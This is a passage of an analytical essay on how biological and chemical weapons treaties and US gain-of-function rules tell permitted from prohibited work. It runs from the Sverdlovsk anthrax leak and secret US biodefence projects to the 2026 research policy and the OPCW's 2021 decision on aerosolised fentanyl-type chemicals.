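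British and West German newspapers eventually reported the story, and American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and that the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had visited the city. All this fitted an accident at a weapons plant. It did not rule out a natural outbreak that had frightened the authorities, although a defence minister would not usually visit a city because of contaminated meat.

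Soviet officials blamed the anthrax outbreak on bad meat. The explanation was reasonable on its face, since anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock and people do catch it from infected carcasses. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against germ weapons, found it plausible when Soviet physicians presented it in the United States in 1988.

The rival explanations predicted different patterns of disease. Contaminated meat would have caused disease in the gut wherever people bought it, while spores escaping into the air would have caused disease in the chest among people in a band downwind of the source. The 2026 review notes that natural anthrax almost always infects the skin, so cases of inhaled anthrax should raise suspicion at once.

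In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led an American team to the city. The team interviewed local physicians, visited cemeteries and examined autopsy specimens, according to the trade magazine Infection Control Today. It also interviewed families, and the Meselson Archive has a photograph of one of these family interviews.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which was parallel to the northerly wind that blew shortly before the outbreak. People had died as far as three miles from the facility, and animals more than 25 miles away. The researchers concluded that an aerosol of anthrax had escaped from the facility.

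The study disproved the contaminated-meat story, which Soviet and Russian officials had defended for ten years, according to The Moscow Times. Meselson told reporters that the study was "definitive proof", and he was right about the source of the spores.

The escape of anthrax did not by itself show the purpose of the work at Compound 19. A laboratory that tests vaccines may also need airborne anthrax, because the vaccinated animals have to inhale the spores. Its filters can also fail. Estimates of how much escaped range from a few milligrams to several kilograms, and the lower estimates would be consistent with vaccine testing.

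The type of anthrax doesn't show what the Soviet military wanted it for either. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, a genetic study of material from the victims, places the strain in a large group found across Europe and Asia. Its results are consistent with claims that the military's strain, Anthrax 836, came from a rodent in the city of Kirov in the mid-1950s. But a vaccine researcher could have had good reasons to keep the same strain. Even the much fuller data of Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, can only identify the bacterium's relatives.

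### Defectors, an admission and the Trilateral visits

Insiders supplied the evidence of the programme's purpose. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a weapons programme far larger than Western governments had supposed. Alibekov defected in 1992. He told PBS Frontline that workers at the Sverdlovsk facility had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter, and that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown towards the city. Nobody can check that figure. Alibekov had not worked at Compound 19, so his account of the accident was second-hand, but he knew Biopreparat's purpose because he had run much of it.

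Pasechnik's defection also led British and American experts to tour four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, near Moscow, they saw chambers for testing aerosols, which their hosts said were for defensive research. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, a staff member mentioned work with smallpox, which senior managers then denied. The visitors left with strong suspicions, but their hosts had offered an explanation for everything they had seen.

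The denials ended after the government changed. In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, issued a decree forbidding work that broke the convention. In May he said in a newspaper interview that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia then told the United Nations that an offensive programme had run from 1946 until March 1992, but Britain and the United States thought the declaration was incomplete.

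In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States issued the Trilateral Statement to resolve remaining concerns. In it, Russia said it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their funding by 30 per cent. Someone applying the types-and-quantities test might have asked what work the remaining staff were doing. The statement provided for visits to non-military sites at any time, with visits to military sites to follow.

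British and American teams visited four Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. Russian teams then visited three sites in the United States and one in Britain, including a Pfizer plant at Vigo, Indiana, that the US Army had built in the Second World War to make germ weapons. The Russian visitors reportedly saw the old installations as a sign of dormant military capacity, much as Western visitors had seen the tanks at Russian plants. The governments never agreed on terms for visiting military sites, and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s. PBS Frontline noted that Western inspectors had still not been allowed into the Sverdlovsk facility.

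### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed three secret American projects. They gave a fuller account in their book *Germs* (2001).

Clear Vision was a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) project. The agency worried that somebody might be selling a Soviet-designed bomblet, a small bomb that a larger weapon scatters over its target. Its contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute in Ohio, built copies and tested how well they would spread their contents, using harmless stand-ins for germs.

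For Bacchus, a Pentagon agency had a small germ factory built at the Nevada Test Site from equipment anyone could buy. The agency wanted to know whether terrorists or a hostile state could do the same unnoticed, and what traces such a plant would leave. The staff grew about a kilogram of bacteria that resemble anthrax but do not cause the disease. Farmers spray one such bacterium on crops to kill insects.

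The Defense Intelligence Agency took over Jefferson, which was still a plan when the story appeared. Russian scientists had published a paper in 1997 about a genetically modified anthrax strain that overcame a vaccine in hamsters. The United States had asked Russia for a sample but had not received one, so the agency proposed to make the strain itself and test the American vaccine against it.

The government said that all three projects complied with the convention. Its case rests on the word "protective" in Article I. An army can't design a mask, a detector or a vaccine without knowing what it has to stop, and some questions can be answered only by studying the actual threat. The argument is strongest for Jefferson, because finding out whether a vaccine protects against a particular strain eventually requires exposing vaccinated animals to that strain.

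Critics replied that "protective" was never meant to cover such work, since the negotiators' examples had been items such as masks and filters. They argued that building a copy of a weapon in order to study it does not change what it is, and that a state that builds and tests one learns things an attacker would want to know. They also objected that the United States had not reported the projects in the yearly declarations that parties exchange to build confidence. Officials had reportedly disagreed about whether Clear Vision was legal.

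### Applying the treaty's words

Bacchus passes the types-and-quantities test fairly easily. Its bacteria were harmless to people, and testing whether a small plant could make a kilogram unnoticed required making about a kilogram. The tanks were ordinary commercial equipment. The project also showed how to build a cheap, inconspicuous germ factory, but the convention doesn't restrict knowledge.

Jefferson also passes, though less comfortably. A vaccine trial needs very little anthrax, so a gram or so would be easy to justify, but a kilogram would not. The type is more worrying, since an attacker would prefer a strain that defeats vaccines. But a vaccine tester needs that same strain, in about the same small amount as a weapons designer at an early stage, so the test can't be used to distinguish between them.

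The test does not apply to Clear Vision, because it belongs to the first paragraph of Article I, which covers germs and toxins, and the bomblets contained no germs that could serve as a weapon. Weapons and means of delivery fall under the second paragraph, which bans those designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". That paragraph does not mention quantities or make an exception for protective work.

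The government could answer that Battelle had designed its copies for a test chamber, so they were never "designed" for a hostile purpose. The critics could reply that design is a property of the object, and that Soviet engineers had designed this one to spread disease. The critics' reading fits the wording better. They can also cite what the United States told Switzerland in the dispute over the Swiss reservation, that the ban covered items whose design showed they could have no other use. The only other apparent use for a germ bomblet is research into how such bomblets work.

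It is less certain that Clear Vision should be banned. A few bomblets without germs are not an arsenal, and the agency had good reason to study a weapon that might have been for sale. But if the treaty allowed replicas for study, any weapons designer could call a prototype a replica. The two would then differ in how many were made, what they were filled with and what the military planned to do with them, and no treaty body has the power to investigate any of these.

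If American analysts had found the same three undeclared projects in Russia (a tested germ bomblet, a hidden production plant in the desert and a plan for vaccine-resistant anthrax), they would very likely have reported an offensive programme. A defender of the American projects can point out that they lacked, above all, large-scale production and a stock of filled weapons. These differences of quantity separate Clear Vision from Stepnogorsk well, but they appear only once a programme has grown large, and seeing them requires access. Quantity is therefore of little use for judging a programme that consists of research.

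### Why there are no inspectors

Governments did try to create an inspectorate. In September 1994 the parties set up the Ad Hoc Group, a negotiating body open to all of them, which began work in January 1995. *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2024) quotes the group's mandate, which was to consider "possible verification measures" for a legally binding agreement. The measures had to be reliable and cost-effective, but also "as non-intrusive as possible". By 2001 the chairman had a complete draft protocol. Like the chemical treaty, it relied on declarations, site visits and investigations of suspected violations.

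The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the protocol that July. He said the traditional approach to arms control "is not a workable structure for biological weapons". His government believed the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter cheats, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

The doubt about verification has merit. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain one month and a weapons strain the next, and staff can sterilise it before a visit. The experts who toured Biopreparat in 1991 knew roughly what to look for from Pasechnik's information, but they still left without proof strong enough that their hosts had to accept it.

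Iraq, however, is the best evidence that the types-and-quantities test can work. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors could not find a germ weapons programme, and Iraq denied having had an offensive one. The inspectors then applied the test to an ingredient by adding up Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient on which bacteria feed. Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes, mostly in 1988, while its hospitals needed perhaps 200 kilograms a year for diagnosis. Some 17 tonnes were missing. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made germs for weapons.

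The inspectors in Iraq had powers that no ordinary treaty would give them, because the Security Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated country. Yet Iraq admitted to filling bombs and missiles with germs only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected that August. A state that made its own growth medium would also be harder to catch. But the case does show that a biological weapons programme can leave evidence that inspectors can count.

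Supporters of the protocol also replied that Mahley had judged it by the wrong standard. A group at the University of Bradford wrote dozens of papers for the negotiators. Its leader, Graham Pearson, had run Porton Down, Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment. In July 2001 the group argued that the protocol was meant to produce more and better information about relevant sites, so that confidence could build up over years, and had never aimed at proof. In a paper the next month, the group called the American decision "A Huge Mistake based on Illogical Assessments".

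Repeated declarations and visits would have given analysts a record against which a sudden change in a site's staff or equipment might have stood out. But Biopreparat had real vaccine lines to show visitors, so the same process might also have built confidence in a false account.

The American worry about secrets was more specific than Mahley's statement suggested. Officials told the New York Times that the need to hide projects like the three it had uncovered was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. The fear that inspectors will learn too much is compatible with the fear that they will learn too little, since a visitor might easily copy down a company's production method and miss a weapons project two buildings away. But the chemical treaty had already addressed the risk to company secrets with rules that let a site cover equipment and restrict access, and industry has lived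 with them. Governments that run secret defensive work have a harder choice, because the details they most want to hide, such as the weak points of a vaccine, are the ones that would show the work to be defensive.

Mahley later gave a less flattering account of how Washington reached its position. He wrote in 2010, according to Dando and Whitby, that a protocol had never been a priority for senior American leaders. He said agencies had done enough work to show that other countries' proposals were unsatisfactory, but not to find something better. He also complained that many Western delegations had treated the chemical treaty as their model, which he called a "second albatross" around the negotiations' neck. His account weakens the claim that verification was impossible, since his government had not seriously looked for an alternative.

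### The working group since 2022

The deadlock lasted until the convention's review conference in late 2022, where the United States said it was willing to explore "possible verification measures". The conference created a working group with seven topics, one of which is compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the group decides by consensus and must report to the next review conference in 2027.

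Progress since then has been slow. In October 2025, *Statement on Biological Weapons* (Lentzos, 2025), which Emma Ohlson of Pace University delivered to a United Nations committee, pointed out that the convention still lacked a formal verification mechanism. By then the United States was inviting countries to join its own initiative to use artificial intelligence to help monitor the treaty. According to SIPRI, procedural deadlocks at the end of 2025 prevented the working group from adopting a substantive report. *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) records that the group's February 2026 session brought "modest progress" and another procedural report.

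The latest session, from 17 to 21 August 2026, also ended with only a procedural report, but the draft of the final report advanced. Delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of its text at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This agreement is provisional, and any state can reopen it if the whole package fails. On the first day, several delegations had refused to confirm publicly some passages agreed in private consultations. Russia and Iran had raised objections in earlier sessions, and the United States now raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

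On the last day delegates accepted a Dutch compromise on what future verification talks should cover. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, the Dutch delegate said the new text follows the structure of Article I. One part covers prohibited activities, another agents and toxins "including quantities", and a third equipment and means of delivery. Governments may therefore soon discuss how much of an agent or toxin a peaceful purpose can justify, which the convention has left open since 1972.

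The group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic about reaching agreement at that session, but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". An agreement would not create an inspectorate. The draft provides for another working group on verification, and delegates have not settled whether the measures that group discusses could be legally binding. CBW Events reports that some individual delegates already wonder whether a different forum would be better. Richard Guthrie, who wrote the report, considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice, because investigating alleged attacks would fall within its remit. Its parties could do that without agreeing on what counts as defensive research.

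## Gain-of-function rules: regulating research by its expected result

Outsiders had to work out why the Soviet and American governments wanted the pathogens in their biodefence programmes. The purpose was much clearer in 2011, when two groups of virologists altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. They wanted to learn whether the virus could ever cause a human pandemic, but critics feared that the experiments themselves might cause one.

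Such work is known as gain-of-function research. Biologists use the phrase for any change, often harmless, that gives an organism a new or stronger property, but in American policy it usually means a change that makes a germ more dangerous. Since 2012 the US government has tried to regulate this research by its expected result, so its rules are a practical test of an effect-based definition.

### The ferret experiments

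The virus, H5N1, was devastating bird populations. Few people had caught it, but more than half of those known to have been infected had died. It did not spread from person to person, but health officials feared that a mutation would allow it to. The two groups, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, found that an altered virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people.

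The draft papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on legitimate research that others could misuse. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes how the board first recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out details that could help someone with bad intentions. In March 2012 it reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish an updated version of one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish a revised version of the other. By then 39 flu researchers, including the lead authors, had agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, though the pause lasted a year.

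The Biological Weapons Convention did not forbid any of this. Studying how a natural disease might become a pandemic is a peaceful purpose, and arguably a prophylactic one. The work passes the types-and-quantities test because an experiment on ferrets needs very little virus, and the scientists needed a strain that spreads between mammals to answer their question. *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* (Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo, 2025) describes the convention as prohibiting research that has no peaceful justification. That goes further than Article I, but the ferret studies would be lawful even under that reading.

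The danger was that the virus might escape or that somebody else might copy it, and the virologists' good intentions could prevent neither. In 2014 leading US government laboratories reported that staff had shipped live anthrax in place of killed samples, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a milder flu virus with H5N1. None of these incidents involved a germ that scientists had made more dangerous, but they showed that even the best-equipped laboratories have accidents.

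### From listed germs to expected results

In March 2012 the US government published a policy on dual-use research of concern. It gave extra scrutiny to federally funded projects that used one of 15 listed germs and toxins and could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce any of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful or more transmissible. The ferret studies would have met both conditions.

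In 2013, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a framework for H5N1 research that added a second stage. A project's expected result determined whether it needed high-level review. The reviewers then had to consider its purpose, because they could approve it only if it addressed a question of high significance to public health. They also had to find that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this requirement the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the criteria. If a germ would probably never exist outside the laboratory that built it, research on it mainly protects people against a danger that the research created.

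On 17 October 2014, after that year's accidents, the White House paused funding for projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the airways of mammals. The pause applied to every government agency, but an agency head could still exempt a project because of its purpose, if the work was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

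The 2017 framework, which ended the pause for HHS, dropped the list of viruses. It covered research expected to produce, through enhancement, a pathogen likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, whatever organism the scientists started from. It also exempted surveillance and vaccine development. White House officials drew these exemptions from the advisory board's examples of work that would not usually need review, although the board had said that any study producing such a pathogen should be reviewed.

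Suppose two laboratories planned to make the same dangerous virus, one to develop a vaccine and the other to study evolution. Under the 2017 wording, only the second would need a review, though an escape from either would be equally bad. In 2023 the advisory board concluded that the need for review should not depend on the purpose of the work, and the policy of May 2024 removed the exemptions. Under that policy, vaccine researchers had to argue to reviewers that the benefits of their work justified the risk.

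The 2024 policy also lowered the threshold from highly virulent pathogens to those likely to cause "moderate to severe" disease, and it dropped the No Blue Sky principle. Epstein finds this deletion hard to explain. He worries that researchers could now justify almost any risk by saying that fundamental knowledge might one day be useful. He also finds gaps in the policy's wording. It referred to modifying "any pathogen", so it didn't cover dangerous organisms that scientists might make from harmless ones.

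### The executive order and its replacement

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace the policy and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order covers work on any infectious agent or toxin if the work is aimed at one of seven outcomes and could have significant consequences for society. As Delarosa and colleagues explain, the seven outcomes came from earlier policies, which had applied them only to defined categories of germs. The condition about consequences for society was new to the rules that research institutions applied.

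Officials had 120 days to write the new policy and took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It withholds federal money from any project that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes are:

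- making an agent more harmful;
- undermining immunity or vaccines;
- giving it resistance to treatment or helping it evade detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing the hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The three verbs require different evidence. An official can often learn what a project "seeks" from the grant application, while judging "substantial risk" requires a forecast. Whether the project "achieves" the outcome becomes clear only in the laboratory, so a scientist who gets a dangerous result by surprise must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

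"Seeks" refers to a purpose, but in a narrower sense than the weapons conventions use. A virologist may seek a more transmissible virus to design a vaccine against it. The vaccine justifies her work under the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the American policy, however, seeking the transmissible virus is enough to meet the first part of the definition, and officials consider the vaccine only when they weigh the consequences.

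The policy leaves unclear how much a medical purpose counts in a project's favor. It appears to exempt the development of essential medical products and countermeasures, which it states it does not prohibit, but a footnote to the definition says only that this benefit "should be weighed" against the harm to society. A scientist who wants to make a drug-resistant germ to test a new drug can cite both passages, but she cannot be sure that either protects her.

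| Rule | Result that brings research under the rule | Where purpose matters |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 dual-use policy | One of seven effects, reasonably anticipated, in one of 15 listed agents | Officials weigh benefits against risks |
| 2014 funding pause | A more harmful or transmissible influenza, MERS or SARS virus, reasonably anticipated | Waiver for urgent health or security needs |
| 2017 framework | An enhanced pathogen likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, reasonably anticipated | Surveillance and vaccine work exempt; reviewers weigh benefits |
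| 2024 policy on enhanced pathogens | An enhanced pathogen likely to spread widely and cause moderate to severe disease, reasonably anticipated | No exempt fields; reviewers weigh benefits |
| 2025 executive order | One of seven outcomes in any agent or toxin, with possible significant consequences for society | The result that the project seeks |
| 2026 policy | One of the same outcomes, if the project seeks it, achieves it or runs a substantial risk of it | The result that the project seeks; officials weigh medical benefits |

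The 2026 policy has a separate category for "potential" dangerous research, which could produce one of the outcomes. A project in this category can receive money only after a new independent body has confirmed that it is not dangerous research in the full sense. Reviewers under the 2017 framework could approve creating a dangerous pathogen if the benefits were great enough, but under the new policy, a plan to reduce the risks must change the experiment so that no dangerous research takes place.

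Much therefore depends on the line between "potential" and "substantial risk". Under the policy, research has the potential for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", a phrase from the 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated". The policy does not define "substantial risk". If experts put the chance of a more transmissible virus at 10 per cent, the project surely needs a review, but officials could reasonably disagree about whether it is banned. A law-firm analysis, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, calls the distinction critical and advises institutions to develop procedures they can defend.

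The new system was still incomplete in late 2026. The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance to research institutions, though another passage allows 180 days for agency guidance. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, announced in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the projects it had flagged in 2025 would stay paused until the review body and the guidance were in place. NIH does not appear to have published its guidance by early December.

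### Four reviews in seven years, then more than 200 flagged awards

In the about seven years that the 2017 framework was in force at HHS, officials reviewed four proposals. They approved two in 2018 after changes meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks. They funded only the less dangerous parts of a third and rejected the fourth, which they received in 2024. According to Epstein, the low number surprised people who had helped write the policy.

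He compares it with a survey in which biosafety professionals said whether their institutions did research that might create enhanced pathogens of this kind. Of 361 who answered, 63 said yes. Some may have worked at the same institution, but the answers still suggest that dozens of institutions did such research, while there was fewer than one review a year. Either the respondents thought the category was much broader than it was, or most of the research was not being reviewed. Either would be a problem for the rule, since biosafety professionals are among the people who have to apply it.

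The best-known dispute over coverage concerned an NIH grant for work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework applied. As a precaution, it required the laboratory to stop and report back if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original strain. NIH has said the viruses in this project were too genetically different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have produced it.

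At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, denied it. Epstein traces the dispute to their different definitions of "gain-of-function". Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that needed review under the 2017 framework.

The growth limit in the grant was a sensible addition to a forecast because a laboratory can measure growth. But growth in a culture is only a rough guide to how a virus would behave in people. The limit also takes effect only after the virus has been created.

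The 2025 order had the opposite problem from the 2017 framework. NIH told grant holders to look for dangerous research among their own projects, and its leaders asked the infectious diseases institute for a list of projects that might fall under the definition. The institute's staff drew up a list, then removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous. NIH said in a post, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that the staff had done so "inappropriately" and that its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

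NIH suspended more than 40 awards, and Memoli flagged another 172 for possible suspension, according to the Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation. By its count, at least 22 of the suspended awards concerned tuberculosis. The group disputes that the order covered them and describes them as basic studies of the bacterium. But tuberculosis researchers study why drugs stop working, and an experiment that produces a resistant strain matches one of the seven outcomes almost word for word. Whether it could also have significant consequences for society is a matter of judgement. *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, a 2026 paper, notes that both researchers and NIH's own policy office reportedly struggled to apply the criteria consistently.

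The jump from four reviews to more than 200 suspended or flagged awards is partly due to wording, since the order covers far more kinds of germs and results than the 2017 framework did. But NIH staff and their superiors applied the same order and produced lists of different lengths, because the staff tried to decide which projects were dangerous while their superiors wanted to pause every project that might be. An effect-based rule needs to specify what happens to doubtful cases, and who decides them, at least as carefully as it defines the effect.

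### Are expected results just guesses?

Some researchers object that nobody can know the properties of a new pathogen before making it, and that if they could, there would be no need for the experiment. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to apply before the experiment is done, so it has to rely on what researchers can reasonably anticipate.

This reply shows that forecasts are necessary, but not that they are accurate, and four reviews are too few to judge their accuracy. The objection is much weaker for some experiments than for others. The flu researchers of 2011 were investigating whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, so a transmissible virus was easy to anticipate. Forecasting is harder in exploratory work, where a scientist changes a gene to find out what it does.

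The other main objection is that such rules stop useful work. In July 2025 ASM (2025), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions included research "long recognized as essential to public health" and would hamper the development of treatments and diagnostic tests. A year later, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research on disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

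Supporters of the ban think better facilities are not enough. Delarosa and colleagues, who served on federal review boards, argue that reviewers should assume containment can fail and consider whether society could accept the consequences. Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the 2026 policy because he reads it as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He also likes its treatment of doubtful cases, since no list could cover everything biologists might do. Epstein accepts that it is usually unreasonable to demand specific benefits from basic research, because only money and effort are at stake, but he thinks the demand is fair when an accident could start a pandemic.

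That is a good argument for stopping the most dangerous experiments, but not for stopping harmless ones by mistake. The 2026 policy gives scientists strong reasons to be too cautious. A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the new review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not covered. But a researcher who drops a promising but doubtful project faces no penalty. Some will probably choose a safer topic even when the reviewers would have let them continue. Ordinary projects may also wait 90 days or more for review, although the policy allows reviews within 30 days for emergencies and national security.

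The rules also leave out much research that could be just as dangerous. Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), in *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, point out that American limits do not bind other countries, whose scientists may continue the work. Within the United States, the ban covers only federally funded research. An institution that takes no federal money is "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures and may lose eligibility for future funding if it does not. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation.

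## Three disputes over a claimed purpose: policing chemicals, scientific whaling and peaceful nuclear explosions

The US government could rewrite its gain-of-function rules several times in fifteen years because it needed nobody else's consent. Treaties are much harder to change, so when one party seems to be abusing an exemption, the others need a different remedy. In 2021 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to narrow an exemption for police work. In 2014 an international court rejected Japan's claim that it was killing whales for science. The negotiators of the 1996 nuclear test ban stopped trying to distinguish peaceful explosions from military ones and prohibited both.

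### The police exemption

The last item on the chemical treaty's list of permitted purposes is "law enforcement including domestic riot control", which lets police keep tear gas. The treaty defines a riot control agent as a chemical, not listed in any Schedule, that quickly irritates the senses or disables people, with effects that "disappear within a short time" once exposure ends. Soldiers may not use these agents as a method of warfare.

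The wording could allow police to use more than tear gas. The word "including" implies that law enforcement covers more than riots, and nothing in the list limits police to riot control agents. The special rules for Schedule 1 exclude sarin, but most anaesthetics are not on any Schedule. The treaty does not define law enforcement, and IDSA (2018), an Indian defence institute, pointed out that no OPCW policymaking body had addressed its nature and scope. A government could therefore argue that its police may use any unscheduled poison if the types and quantities suit law enforcement.

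### The Moscow theatre siege

On the evening of 23 October 2002, more than 40 Chechen separatists took over 900 people hostage in the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow. They had wired the building with explosives, and 18 suicide bombers sat among the audience. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), Russian security forces pumped a gas through the ventilation system early on 26 October and stormed the building a few minutes later. The forces shot most of the suicide bombers, who were unconscious. No explosion followed, and more than 730 hostages got out.

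Moscow prosecutors concluded a year later that 125 people had died as a result of the assault and that the hostage-takers had killed five others. They blamed most of the 125 deaths on a combination of stress, thirst, lack of sleep, stale air and the gas, and called the gas's role "only indirect". Two American experts consulted by a victim's parent disagreed. Mark Wheelis, a microbiologist, said the authorities should have expected many deaths, because the dose of such a drug that makes people unconscious is close to the dose that kills them. Martin Furmanski, a toxicologist, pointed out that no hostage had died of a medical cause for three days and then scores died within minutes of the gas's release, which thirst and tiredness can't easily explain.

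Russia's security service said only that it had used a mixture based on derivatives of fentanyl, an opioid painkiller and anaesthetic. It kept the formula secret even from the investigators. Scientists later analysed clothing from two survivors and urine from a third. According to *The risk of developing more potent fentanyl analogs*, a 2025 review, they found remifentanil, which acts very quickly, and carfentanil, which vets use to immobilise animals.

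The rescuers' purpose was probably genuine. Relatives of the dead told the European court that the authorities had cared more about killing the hostage-takers than saving the hostages. The judges noted that a prosecutor had cited Russia's international prestige as one reason for the assault, but they thought this was too little to prove bad faith. They also ruled that using the gas had not violated the right to life, because it was "not supposed to kill" and left the hostages a high chance of survival. Russia lost on other points. The Russian Federation's (2013) summary for the Council of Europe lists a late evacuation, poor coordination, inadequate medical help and the lack of an effective investigation.

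The judges were applying human rights law, not the chemical treaty, and they lacked the information needed for a types-and-quantities test. The government told them it had based the dose on an "average person's reaction", and they replied that they could not evaluate the dosage.

The average dose is a poor guide to safety when a drug is released into a theatre, because some people inhale much more than others. Suppose that the drug kills at five times the dose that puts people to sleep (an illustrative ratio). An anaesthetist can stay within that range by measuring each patient's dose and watching the patient's breathing. But if somebody next to a vent inhales ten times as much as somebody in the back row, any release strong enough to put the back row to sleep will kill people near the vent. The chemical then can't achieve its purpose safely, even if that purpose is sincere.

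### Narrowing the exemption by vote

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board used much the same reasoning in April 2018. It found that chemicals acting on the central nervous system "can have a very low safety margin when delivered as an aerosol", because they spread unevenly, people react to them differently, and police need them to work fast. It also found that these chemicals do not count as riot control agents, since their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation. That November some 40 governments issued a joint paper, the OPCW's *Aerosolisation of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals for Law Enforcement Purposes* (2018).

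Three years later they got a decision, the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), under which spraying such chemicals is "understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision does not address any other permitted purpose, so hospitals can go on using fentanyl. It also states that devices specifically designed to harm people by releasing these chemicals would be chemical weapons. Because the understanding rests on the current state of science, the decision includes a request that the advisory board keep reviewing the subject.

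The drafters defined what they excluded by a combination of how a chemical acts on the body, how it is delivered and what it is used for, without naming any chemicals. Like the general purpose criterion, the rule therefore covers a new opioid as soon as someone invents it. Officials also don't have to judge whether a police force is sincere about why it plans to spray an anaesthetic into a building, because the rule excludes that use whatever the force's reasons.

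Supporters also worried that armies could present weapons work as police work. Developing a fentanyl spray for police would require much the same chemistry, devices and trials as developing one for military use. After the vote, the US State Department said countries could no longer hide offensive work on these chemicals "under the guise" of law enforcement, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents* (2021).

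The decision had 52 co-sponsors, according to the OPCW (2021), and passed on 1 December 2021 by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) names China, Iran and Russia among the opponents. India, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa abstained. When consensus fails, the treaty requires a two-thirds majority of those voting for or against, so the sponsors won easily, even though a third of the states present had not supported them.

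That March, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW had complained that nobody could say which chemicals the text covered, or even roughly how many (Shulgin, 2021, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*). He expected new export licences and end-user certificates for substances that farmers and drug makers buy every day. He also warned that a hospital device that gives patients an aerosol painkiller might count as a chemical weapon. After the vote, TASS quoted him as saying that about 10,000 substances were involved.

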